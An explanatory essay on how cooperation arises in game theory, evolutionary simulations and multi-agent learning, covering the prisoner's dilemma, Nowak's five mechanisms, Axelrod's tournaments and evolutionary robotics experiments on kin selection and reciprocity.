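# How cooperation emerges in evolving and learning agents, and what it means for advanced AI

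## What is cooperation among agents, and how can evolution or learning produce it?

Cooperation is behaviour that benefits another agent or the group, and it often requires the one who acts to give something up. An agent is anything that chooses between actions and fares better or worse as a result, such as an animal, a person or a computer program. Defection means taking the benefit of others' cooperation without cooperating in return. Natural selection spreads the traits of whoever leaves the most offspring, so biologists have long puzzled over why cooperation is so common. Economists ask a similar question about self-interested people. Computer scientists ran into the problem when they began letting several programs evolve or learn in a shared environment, where some came to cooperate and others came to exploit one another.

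One question about such agents is which conditions lead to cooperation and which lead to exploitation. Another is whether the settings that produce cooperation also favour general capability, meaning competence across many different tasks, including tasks the agent never met in training. If they do, letting agents interact might make highly capable general AI more likely, though "more likely" can mean several things.

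### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of the conflict is a game for two players, the prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story in which a prosecutor offers each of two suspects freedom for testifying against the other. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With the usual numbers, the payoffs (Row's first, then Column's) are:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
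|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each of the four payoffs has a conventional letter. T = 5 is the temptation to defect against a cooperator, R = 3 is the reward for mutual cooperation, P = 1 is the punishment for mutual defection, and S = 0 is the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating alone. Any numbers with T > R > P > S give the same dilemma.

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So Row does better by defecting whatever Column does, and since the game is symmetric, the same is true for Column. Both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

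Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. The idea goes back to *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950), which proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided players may randomise. Randomising does not add another equilibrium here, because defecting always earns more. If Column cooperates with probability *q*, Row earns 3*q* on average by cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* by defecting. The difference is 1 + *q*, which is positive for every value of *q*.

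The prisoner's dilemma also arises in ordinary trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the example of Bill, who has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose, who has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each would most like to have both caps. Each is better off keeping their own cap whatever the other does, yet both prefer swapping to not swapping. This is why so much trade needs contracts, shops or reputations to work.

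### Why repetition changes the problem

In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this kind one hundred times in a row. The players did not always defect. Nash, commenting on a draft, pointed out that a hundred rounds between the same two people are one long game, in which each player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves.

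How much that helps depends on whether the players know which round is last. If both know that it is round 100, cooperating in that round can't bring them any later benefit, so both defect. Cooperating in round 99 then can't earn cooperation in round 100, so both defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The argument doesn't apply if the players don't know which round is last, because it has to start from that round.

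Suppose that after every round there is a probability *w* of another one, and that Column plays a strategy known as Grim: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. Row can cooperate throughout and expect 3/(1 − *w*) in total. Or Row can defect, collect 5 once, and get 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating is at least as good when *w* is one half or more. At *w* = 0.9, which means ten rounds on average, cooperation brings 30 and defection 14. Two Grim players are then in equilibrium, and they cooperate in every round. (Taking turns at exploiting each other would be worse for both, since the average of 5 and 0 is only 2.5.)

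Two players who always defect are still in equilibrium, because neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. Repetition therefore adds cooperative equilibria without removing the one where both always defect, so the question becomes which equilibrium a pair of agents will reach.

Real players may also fail to exploit a known ending. Nash doubted that people could reason backwards through a hundred moves, and small neural networks seem to be similarly limited. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) use exactly 100 rounds to approximate an endless game, because networks of the size they train behave about as they would if the game had no end.

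### Coordination is a different difficulty

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting but all do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. It is easy to confuse with a pure coordination problem, such as two drivers meeting on a narrow road. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely, and otherwise they crash. Their interests don't conflict, and neither can gain by breaking a convention that the other follows. The only difficulty is that there are two good conventions and both drivers must choose the same one.

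Agents that share a goal can still fail to coordinate if they follow different conventions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes an experiment with two copies of GPT-3.5, by then an old language model. The experimenters trained both copies to make way for emergency vehicles, one by pulling over to the right, following US practice, and the other by pulling over to the left, following an Indian convention. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without the special training failed in 2 of 40.

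The distinction matters because greater ability may affect the two kinds of problem differently. Agents that communicate and predict one another better should generally coordinate better. But greater ability won't necessarily improve outcomes in a social dilemma, because a more able agent may simply be better at taking advantage of others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that outcomes in social dilemmas could get worse as capabilities improve.

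Some games, such as chess, are also pure conflict: one player's gain is always the other's loss, which leaves no room for cooperation. Such games are less common than their fame suggests. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) draws on a catalogue of the 144 distinct games in which two players have two moves each and rank the four outcomes, and the great majority of these games contain at least some common interest.

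### One generation of evolution

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that selects candidate agents by their score, called fitness, and copies them with variations. The researcher does not specify how the candidates should play. *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012) gives a clear example. Its population is 50 small neural networks, which start out random. One generation goes like this.

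1. **Score.** Every network plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against every other. Its fitness is its average payoff per round, minus a charge for the number of neurons it uses.
2. **Select.** The algorithm draws parents at random, with chances in proportion to fitness. A network that scored twice as well as another can expect twice as many offspring.
3. **Copy.** Each offspring inherits its single parent's network.
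4. **Mutate.** Small random changes alter the strength of the connections, and now and then add or remove a neuron. The parents die and the offspring play the next round of games.

McNally and colleagues ran this for 50,000 generations at a time.

If nothing else helps cooperation, selection reduces it. Suppose a large population starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, who meet at random for a single round with the payoffs in the table. Cooperators average 1.5 and defectors average 3, so defectors leave twice as many offspring. Ignoring mutation, the share of cooperators falls from 50 per cent to 33, then 18, then 6 over three generations. The population's average score also falls, from 2.25 to 1.89, then 1.50, then 1.18.

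In this example, natural selection makes everyone worse off generation after generation, because it favours individuals that do better than their neighbours, and a defector always does better than a cooperator next to it. Cooperation can survive when the example's assumptions don't hold, for instance when cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance, or when partners meet again and remember what happened before.

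### One update of a learner

In evolution, each agent keeps the behaviour it was born with, and the population changes. In reinforcement learning, each agent changes its own behaviour by trial and error. It has a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, describe learning as a loop in which the agent observes the state of its environment and acts, the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward, and the agent adjusts its policy in response.

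One of the simplest ways to adjust is to keep a running estimate of what each action is worth. Suppose a learner playing single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma values both actions at 2. It tries defecting, the partner happens to cooperate, and the reward is 5. The learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards what it just received, from 2 to 2.3. Defection now looks better than cooperation, so the learner chooses it more often, while still trying the alternative from time to time in case the estimate is wrong. (The tenth is the learning rate, which the designer sets.)

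In longer tasks, the learner tries to maximize the sum of its rewards over time, usually giving later rewards less weight. If each step's reward gets 0.9 times the weight of the one before, the weighted sum is the same as the expected total for a player who has a 0.9 chance of another round after each round.

### Why several learners at once are unstable

The methods behind that loop assume that the environment stays the same, so that an action's average reward today is a guide to its reward tomorrow. This assumption fails when the other agent is also learning. By the earlier formula, 1 + 4*q*, defecting is worth 4.6 when the partner cooperates nine times in ten. If the partner then learns to cooperate only one time in ten, the value of defecting falls to 1.4, even though the first agent has done nothing differently. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving target problem.

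An agent's best action can also change as other agents learn. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, the example in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), one agent leans towards paper, the other learns to favour scissors, the first reacts to that, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. Changing how fast the agents learn can reduce this cycling. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe an older experiment with this game in which ordinary learners failed to reach the Nash equilibrium (playing each move a third of the time), while learners that adjusted slowly when winning and quickly when losing did reach it.

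An independent learner treats the other agents as part of its environment while it learns. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, notes that such learners may never converge outside a few special cases, but often perform well enough in practice.

Some failures to cooperate come from incentives rather than instability. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the value of defecting changes as the partner learns, but defecting is always the better choice, so two independent learners can move smoothly to mutual defection. The repeated game has both problems. Cooperating is worthwhile against a partner like Grim but wasted on one who always defects, and the partner may change from one to the other while the agent learns. Weis and colleagues describe mutual defection as a frequent result when agents each pursue their own reward, even though cooperative equilibria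 exist.

### Shared reward and individual reward

A designer who controls both agents can remove the dilemma by giving each player the sum of the two payoffs. Mutual cooperation then gives each player 6, a single defection gives each 5, and mutual defection gives each 2, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does. An evolutionary algorithm that scored and copied whole pairs by their joint total would remove the dilemma in the same way.

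Teams that share a reward can still learn slowly, because it is hard to work out which agent's actions earned it. This is called the credit assignment problem. Maisonhaute and colleagues imagine two agents gathering resources for a common reward. One sees a resource and walks away from it just as the other picks one up elsewhere. Both are rewarded, so the first agent learns that walking away was a good idea. Neither agent is tempted to exploit the other, though, because they share the same reward.

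A team that works well under a shared reward is little evidence of whether cooperation can arise among agents that could gain by defecting. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls fully shared reward a particularly easy case that sidesteps the much harder problems. Shared reward also requires someone who can set every agent's reward, and no one has that power over agents that belong to rival firms. The interesting cases are those where agents are rewarded individually or selected on their individual scores.

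### What "more likely" can mean

One reason to expect cooperation to bear on general capability is that cooperating selectively takes some machinery. In the simulation by McNally and colleagues, a network with no neurons between input and output can only repeat its opening move. To return cooperation for cooperation, it needs at least enough structure to respond to the last round. Dealing with a partner that cheats cleverly takes more, and agents that keep adapting to one another may keep creating new challenges for each other (an autocurriculum). But always defecting takes no memory, and remembering one round of a two-move game is far from competence across many tasks.

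The claim that such settings make general AI more likely can then mean that general AI is impossible without them, because they supply something no other kind of training does. It can mean that they produce general AI sooner, although other methods would eventually have produced it too. Or it can mean that general AI is developed through these settings instead of another method, without any change in whether or when it is developed.

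One of these can easily hold without the others. An evolving population might be able to produce a general agent in principle but need so much computation that another method produces one first, in which case evolution wouldn't change the date. If a laboratory training one model by itself would have reached the same capability in the same year, interaction among agents would change only the route. That could still matter a good deal, since an agent that developed its abilities by dealing with rivals may have learned different habits towards others from one that learned alone.

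## When does natural selection favour cooperation?

When cooperators and defectors meet at random and interact only once, natural selection eliminates the cooperators. Several mechanisms can prevent this, and for each one the simplest models give an exact formula for when cooperators win.

Most of these models use a version of the prisoner's dilemma called the donation game. A cooperator gives the other player a benefit *b* at a cost *c* to itself, where *b* is larger than *c*, and a defector gives nothing. Two cooperators therefore get *b* − *c* each, and two defectors get nothing. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses *c* and the defector gains *b*. For example, if *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, two cooperators get 2 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1.

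The mathematical biologist Martin Nowak brought together five mechanisms that can rescue cooperation in this game. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives each one a threshold:

| Mechanism | Condition | With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | *r* > *c*/*b* | relatedness *r* above 1/3 |
| Direct reciprocity | *w* > *c*/*b* | probability *w* of another round above 1/3 |
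| Indirect reciprocity | *q* > *c*/*b* | probability *q* of knowing a partner's reputation above 1/3 |
| Network reciprocity | *b*/*c* > *k* | fewer than three neighbours (*k*) each |
| Group selection | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m* | maximum group size *n* less than twice the number of groups *m* |

### Kin selection

A gene that makes its carriers help others can spread if the help goes mostly to other carriers. Relatedness, *r*, measures how much more likely an agent's partner is than a random member of the population to share the agent's heritable traits.

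Suppose each individual has a fraction *r* of its interactions with relatives, who behave as it does, and the rest with random members of the population. Cooperators and defectors receive the same amount of help in the random interactions. In the interactions with relatives, a cooperator receives *b* and a defector receives nothing. The cooperator also loses *c* in every interaction, so it is ahead by *rb* − *c*, which is positive when *r* > *c*/*b*. This condition is Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist William Hamilton.

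The result doesn't depend on the share of cooperators in the population. If the rule holds, cooperators do better whether they are rare or common, so they can spread even from a very small share.

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane anticipated the rule when he remarked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins. Relatedness is 1/2 between brothers and 1/8 between cousins, so either rescue would exactly offset the loss of his own life genetically. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the rule favours helping a brother but not a cousin. The derivation requires only that partners tend to behave alike, whether or not they are family. Researchers have tested the rule on simulated robots whose relatedness they could set.

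### Direct reciprocity

Unrelated agents can sustain cooperation if the same two meet repeatedly. Nowak's rule comes from comparing a strategy that always defects with tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

If *w* is again the probability of another round, a game lasts 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players earn 2 in every round, so each expects 2/(1 − *w*) in total. A defector facing tit-for-tat gets 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, because both players defect from then on. Tit-for-tat can therefore resist defectors if 2/(1 − *w*) is more than 3, so *w* must exceed 1/3. In general, the condition is (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*.

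At *w* = 0.5, the tit-for-tat pair earn 4 each and the defector earns 3, so cooperation holds. At *w* = 0.2, the average game lasts only 1.25 rounds, so the pair earn 2.5 each. The defector still earns 3, and cooperation fails.

Passing this threshold protects cooperation that is already common, but it doesn't explain how cooperation gets started. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 in the first round of every game, while the defectors lose nothing to each other. Suppose a share *x* of the population plays tit-for-tat and *w* = 0.5. Tit-for-tat players then average 4*x* − (1 − *x*), or 5*x* − 1, and defectors average 3*x*, so tit-for-tat does better only if more than half the population plays it. The share needed is much smaller when games are longer. At *w* = 0.9, tit-for-tat does better if more than one player in eighteen uses it.

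In a small population, a rare strategy can also pass that point by chance. Nowak calculated that a single tit-for-tat player among defectors is more likely to take over than a mutant with no advantage or disadvantage if *b*/*c* > (3 − 2*w*)/*w*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, this means *w* > 0.6. But always defecting remains stable against tit-for-tat for any *w* below 1.

### Indirect reciprocity

People also help strangers they don't expect to meet again. This can benefit the helper if others hear about it and are more willing to help people with a good reputation. In Nowak's model, cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors, and *q* is the probability of knowing someone's reputation.

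A cooperator who meets another cooperator gets *b* − *c* = 2. A defector gets help only from cooperators who don't know its reputation, which is worth 3(1 − *q*) on average. Cooperation holds if 2 is more than 3(1 − *q*), or *q* > 1/3. The algebra is the same as for direct reciprocity, with *q* in place of *w*, and cooperation has the same difficulty getting started.

Reputation systems also need a way to judge refusals to help, because if every refusal damages a reputation, cooperators get a bad name for turning defectors away. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) let norms of judgement evolve in a simulation, and the norm that emerged avoids this problem. Under it, individuals earn a good reputation by helping someone good or refusing someone bad, and a bad reputation by doing the reverse.

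Such a norm works most easily when everyone agrees about who is good. Nowak noted in 2006 that nobody had exactly analysed the more realistic case, where people disagree about a person because they have seen or heard different things.

### Networks and groups

Cooperators that remember nothing can still survive if they live next to one another. In one model, every individual in a network has *k* neighbours, and a cooperator gives up a payoff of *c* to help each of them. From time to time a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the gap with offspring. Offspring end up beside their parents, so cooperators form clusters.

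Because of this clustering, a cooperator competing for an empty place has, on average, one more cooperating neighbour than a defector competing for it. The extra neighbour adds *b* to the cooperator's payoff, and helping all *k* neighbours subtracts *kc*. Cooperators therefore have the advantage if *b*/*c* > *k*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, they can spread around a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but not across a square grid, where everyone has four.

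The order of events matters here. If an individual reproduces first and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour, selection favours defectors no matter how large the benefit of cooperation is.

In the group selection model, individuals help only members of their own group, and their offspring stay in it. A group that reaches its maximum size, *n*, may split in two, and if it does, another group dies out. Defectors reproduce faster than cooperators within any mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often. Nowak weights competition within groups by *n* and competition between groups by the number of groups, *m*. Selection favours cooperators if *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*.

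With 20 groups of up to 10 members, natural selection favours cooperation if the benefit is more than 1.5 times the cost, so a ratio of 3 is more than enough. Migration raises the required ratio by the average number of migrants a group receives during its lifetime. An average of one migrant raises it to 2.5, which a ratio of 3 still exceeds, but an average of two raises it to 3.5.

Group selection is closely related to kin selection. If *r* = *m*/(*m* + *n*), the condition for group selection becomes Hamilton's rule, because in both cases the benefits of cooperation go to cooperators more often than they would by chance.

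### What the thresholds assume

The rule for direct reciprocity assumes that nobody makes mistakes. The network and group rules assume that payoffs have only a slight effect on reproduction. The network rule also assumes a large population, and the group rule assumes many groups that rarely split.

All five rules assume the donation game, in which a player who helps gives up the same payoff whatever the other player does. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 don't have this property, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Suppose agents play single rounds with those payoffs and *r* = 0.4. Cooperators then do better than defectors when they are rare and worse when they are common, and the population settles at one third cooperators. So a mechanism may produce some cooperation without making it universal.

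The reciprocity rule also compares only two strategies, tit-for-tat and constant defection. Nowak presents *w* > *c*/*b* as a necessary condition, arguing that if tit-for-tat can't resist constant defection, no cooperative strategy can. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that tit-for-tat can resist other strategies.

### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod investigated this by inviting people to submit programs for the repeated game, usually called the iterated prisoner's dilemma. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the first tournament, for which he recruited mainly experts in game theory. Each of the fourteen programs played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won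 with the highest average score.

Axelrod then held a larger tournament, open to the public, with 63 programs, and tit-for-tat won again. The entrants had the results of the first tournament, but this time they didn't know how long the games would be. Axelrod chose five game lengths at random, averaging 151 rounds, and used the same five for every pair of programs.

Tit-for-tat can't outscore its partner in a match, because it never defects more often than the partner does. It won by earning close to the full reward for mutual cooperation with most partners, while losing little to the others. Axelrod attributed its success to five properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it returns to cooperation when the partner does, it doesn't try to beat its partner, and it is simple enough for others to understand.

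Axelrod and Hamilton applied these ideas to biology in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981). They argued that reciprocity needs neither foresight nor a brain, so it could evolve even in bacteria. They also claimed that tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable if *w* is high enough, meaning that no rare mutant can invade a population that plays it. With Axelrod's payoffs, *w* has to be at least 2/3. A *w* of 1/2 is enough to keep out a player who always defects, but a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating can still invade at that value.

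They also suggested that reciprocity could start among defectors if the first reciprocators were relatives, or if they lived in a cluster and so met each other unusually often. At *w* = 0.9, tit-for-tat players need to play only 5 per cent of their games with each other to earn more than the defectors around them.

### Other opponents and mistakes

The program that ran Axelrod's second tournament is lost, but the code of the 63 entries survives. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the old code working and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the runs. A similar but more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent, so it might have won the original tournament and become famous instead if the random numbers had been different.

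The mix of entries suited tit-for-tat, since the programs cooperated on 75 per cent of moves on average, partly because many entrants had designed theirs with tit-for-tat in mind. When Knight and colleagues added 209 other strategies, mostly from later research, the best of the original entries came 16th. An algorithm had trained 11 of the 15 strategies ahead of it. The new leaders cooperated with each other but seemed to exploit weaker opponents, contrary to Axelrod's advice.

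Tit-for-tat was still hard to beat when most of the entries were from the original tournament. The researchers calculated the result for every possible way of adding four newcomers to the original 63, and tit-for-tat won about three quarters of these tournaments. So "tit-for-tat is best" is a fair summary of how it does against opponents like those it met in 1980.

Tit-for-tat also handles mistakes badly. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one of them defects by accident. The other retaliates in the next round, just as the first goes back to cooperating. The first then retaliates, and they keep taking turns defecting until another accident interrupts them. In an endless donation game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, each player averages 1 per round instead of 2, however rare the accidents are.

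With errors on 1 per cent of moves, cooperation in Axelrod's original field fell from 75 to 65 per cent, and Borufsen's program finished 10th, ahead of tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues point out that this is a little unfair to the original entrants, who might have written more forgiving programs had they known there would be errors.

One remedy is generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes cooperates after the partner has defected. Nowak gives the probability as 1 − *c*/*b*, or two thirds in the example. A permanent defector would then collect 3 in two rounds out of three, an average of 2 per round. Cooperators earn the same, so any more forgiveness would make defection more profitable than cooperation.

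Another remedy is win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats its last move if that move earned one of the two higher payoffs and otherwise switches. If two players use it and one defects by accident, the defector gets a high payoff and defects again, while the exploited player switches to defection. Both then get the low payoff for mutual defection, so both return to cooperation two rounds after the accident.

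*A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993) reports evolutionary simulations by Nowak and Karl Sigmund in which this strategy unexpectedly did better than tit-for-tat. But it is easier to exploit, because it cooperates with a permanent defector every other round. In the example, the defector averages 1.5 per round, which is less than the 2 available from mutual cooperation. If *b* were less than twice *c*, permanent defection would give the higher payoff.

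Which strategy evolves depends on the details of the game. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (2022) describes simulations in which win-stay, lose-shift evolved when players moved at the same time, while strategies resembling generous tit-for-tat evolved when they took turns. Neither result held for games much shorter than ten rounds.

A longer memory may also help cooperation evolve. Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin (2026), in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, simulated 100 agents that made errors on 2 per cent of moves. The agents cooperated on about 81 per cent of moves, and 61 per cent of the population used strategies that took the previous two rounds into account. Cooperation collapsed when the error rate rose above roughly 15 per cent.

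### Why cooperation comes and goes

Axelrod and Hamilton's claim that tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable was too strong. In a population that plays tit-for-tat without mistakes, a player who always cooperates earns the same as everyone else, so selection doesn't remove such players and their numbers can grow by chance.

This eventually lets defectors return. At *w* = 0.5, with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, conditional and unconditional cooperators both earn 4 per game. A defector earns 3 against tit-for-tat but 6 against an unconditional cooperator. Once more than a third of the population cooperates unconditionally, defectors earn more than 4 on average and start to spread. This threshold is higher in longer games, rising to 63 per cent at *w* = 0.9.

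Mistakes speed up the process, because unconditional cooperators don't get caught in rounds of retaliation and so do slightly better than tit-for-tat. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) follows a cycle in a population of 100 that starts with only defectors. A single tit-for-tat mutant has a 1.3 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 1 per cent for a mutant that is no better or worse than the rest. Mutants keep appearing, so tit-for-tat eventually takes over. Unconditional cooperators can then invade easily, and defectors can invade them in turn.

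Cooperation can be common even if it keeps collapsing. *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (2005), by Lorens Imhof, Drew Fudenberg and Nowak, found the same cycle in finite populations, but under some conditions the populations played tit-for-tat almost all of the time.

More elaborate strategies can't escape these cycles altogether. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain that no strategy for the repeated game is evolutionarily stable. For any Nash equilibrium, some mutant does equally well and can drift in, which then allows a second mutant to invade that couldn't have done so alone. García and van Veelen conclude that the average level of cooperation may depend more on which new strategies mutation tends to produce than on how clever the agents are.

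The cycles also make short simulations hard to interpret. When Axelrod later let strategies evolve in populations of 20, cooperation sometimes collapsed within 150 generations. Other early experiments ended with cooperation still high, but García and van Veelen think they hadn't run long enough to show whether it would last.

### Agents that infer motives

Tit-for-tat responds only to its partner's last move. People also consider why their partner made that move, and they treat an accident differently from a betrayal. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) built an agent that does something similar and had it compete in evolutionary simulations.

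The agent, called the Bayesian Reciprocator, keeps an estimate of the probability that each other player is of its own type, and values that player's payoff in proportion to the estimate. Suppose Bob, a Bayesian Reciprocator, can give up 1 unit of payoff to give Alice 3. If Bob's estimate for Alice is *p*, giving is worth 3*p* − 1 to him, so he gives when *p* is more than 1/3. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with *p* in place of relatedness.

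Bob starts with *p* at one half and would therefore give. But suppose Alice moves first and keeps everything. Another Bayesian Reciprocator, or an altruist, would have done that only by accident. If accidents happen 2.5 per cent of the time, Bob uses Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence) to lower *p* from 50 to about 2 per cent, and he stops giving. If Alice had refused just after Bob did, her refusal would have been much weaker evidence of selfishness, because a reciprocator might have done the same.

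In the main simulations, ten agents played games whose costs, benefits and options changed every time, so no fixed rule like tit-for-tat could apply. The Bayesian Reciprocator competed with selfish agents and unconditional altruists, and successful types replaced unsuccessful ones over generations. The Reciprocator became the most common type when each pair played three or more games. With nine games per pair, it stayed ahead of the selfish agents until the error rate reached about 30 per cent.

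Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in the ordinary iterated prisoner's dilemma. Its opponents included tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay, lose-shift, and extortion strategies, which try to keep the larger share of the gains. The simple cooperative strategies broke down when the error rate exceeded 10 per cent. The Bayesian Reciprocator tolerated two to three times as many errors, and it also sustained cooperation in shorter games and when the benefits of cooperation were smaller.

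These results are compatible with García and van Veelen's argument, because the simulations measure how common each type is in the long run, and a population can cooperate most of the time without ever reaching a state that no mutant can disturb. The Bayesian Reciprocator's initial beliefs covered exactly the types of player in the competition. Real agents may lack this advantage, and an unfamiliar type could be harder to identify.

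The same agent could sustain indirect reciprocity without modification. When players met only once but others could watch, it became the most common type as observation became more likely. It tolerated accidental actions well in this setting but was much more sensitive to errors in observation. Selfish agents took over when observers misperceived 7.5 per cent of actions or more. Each agent assumed that the others had seen what it saw, so these errors left them with conflicting beliefs about who deserved help.

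## Does cooperation evolve when behaviour starts from nothing?

In most game models, cooperating is a built-in move, so a single mutation can turn a defector into a competent cooperator. But a real animal has to notice that a partner needs help, reach it and do something useful, and no single gene encodes all of that.

Researchers in evolutionary robotics study this question by evolving the neural networks that control simulated robots. The connections start random, so the first generation can do almost nothing. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) reviews experiments in which robots evolved within a few hundred generations to steer through a maze, return to a charging point and cooperate. The evolved networks produced the same behaviour in real robots.

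### A test of Hamilton's rule

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) used this method in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* to check whether helping evolves when relatedness *r* exceeds the cost-benefit ratio *c*/*b*. They simulated 200 groups of eight small wheeled robots. The robots in each group had to find eight food items in an arena and push them to a white wall. Each robot's genome was a list of the 33 connection weights in its network. Two outputs drove the wheels, and a third determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item or shared it. A robot earned *c* for keeping an item. If it shared the item, it earned nothing and the other seven split *b* equally.

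The algorithm selected robots by their individual scores, and the researchers set the relatedness within each new group by cloning:

| Relatedness | Genomes in a group of eight |
|---|---|
| 0 | eight genomes assigned at random |
| about 0.25 | three genomes, with 3, 3 and 2 copies |
| about 0.5 | three genomes, with 6, 1 and 1 copies |
| about 0.75 | two genomes, with 7 and 1 copies |
| 1 | one genome, with 8 copies |

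For instance, if seven robots in a group of eight share a genome, a randomly chosen robot is one of the seven with probability 7/8. Another random member is then its clone with probability 6/7, so two random members are clones with probability 7/8 × 6/7 = 3/4. The robots couldn't recognise their clones or remember past encounters, so they had no way to favour relatives.

Suppose a robot in this group collects an item when *c* = 1 and *b* = 4. Keeping the item earns the robot's genome 1 point. Sharing it gives each of the other seven robots 4/7 of a point. If the robot is one of the seven copies, six of the others carry its genome, so sharing earns that genome 24/7, or about 3.4 points. If it is the eighth robot, sharing earns its genome nothing. The average over all eight robots is 3 points, which is *rb*. This is more than the 1 point from keeping, so sharing should spread. With *r* = 0.25,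 *c* = 3 and *b* = 4, sharing earns the genome only 1 point on average and keeping earns 3, so sharing should die out.

Both predictions were right. Waibel and colleagues tested all 25 combinations of the five levels of relatedness and five cost-benefit ratios, evolving 20 separate populations for 500 generations in each. The robots initially shared about half of the items they collected. Sharing rose to nearly all items wherever *r* was greater than *c*/*b*, and fell to nearly none wherever *r* was smaller. Where the two were equal, selection favoured neither behaviour. The average stayed near one half, but individual populations drifted up or down and differed from each other more than ten times as much as in the other treatments.

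The usual derivation of the rule assumes that mutations have small effects and that genes act independently. The rule worked this well even though neither assumption held for the robots. When the researchers tested single mutations in two of the treatments, at least 40 per cent changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter, and the effect of a mutation depended on another gene in nearly 60 per cent of cases.

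But the experiment made cooperation easy. Evolution had to build the foraging behaviour, while sharing needed only the right signal from one output neuron, and random networks already produced that signal half the time.

Kin selection can also work without a fitness score or groups assembled by the experimenter. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) put about 2,000 agents with random networks on a grid. The agents ate plants, lost energy by moving, and could reproduce if they had enough energy. They could also give energy to a neighbour, and they evolved to do this more often, and to favour their own offspring more, in worlds where infants had trouble surviving. The benefit of being fed explained only about a quarter of the variation in feeding between runs (on a logarithmic scale). This relationship weakened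 when agents could no longer recognise their offspring, and weakened more when newborns appeared at random places instead of beside their parents.

### Why reciprocity is hard to build

Reciprocity requires more complex behaviour than sharing with whoever is nearby. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, André and Nolfi (2016) studied robots that had to evolve helping behaviour from scratch. Two robots foraged in the same arena, and from time to time one got stuck and changed colour. The stuck robot would eventually free itself, but it did so five times faster if its partner came close and waited there. The partner lost foraging time by helping.

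In ten populations where each robot's partner was a clone, the robots evolved to stop foraging and release a stuck partner. The best of them helped about four times as often as they would have by chance. In another ten populations, where the partners were unrelated, the robots evolved to avoid stuck partners.

The researchers then gave unrelated robots a memory, an extra input showing how often the current partner had helped them. Each pair stayed together throughout a trial, so a robot could return help or withhold it. After 2,000 generations, none of the ten populations had evolved reciprocity.

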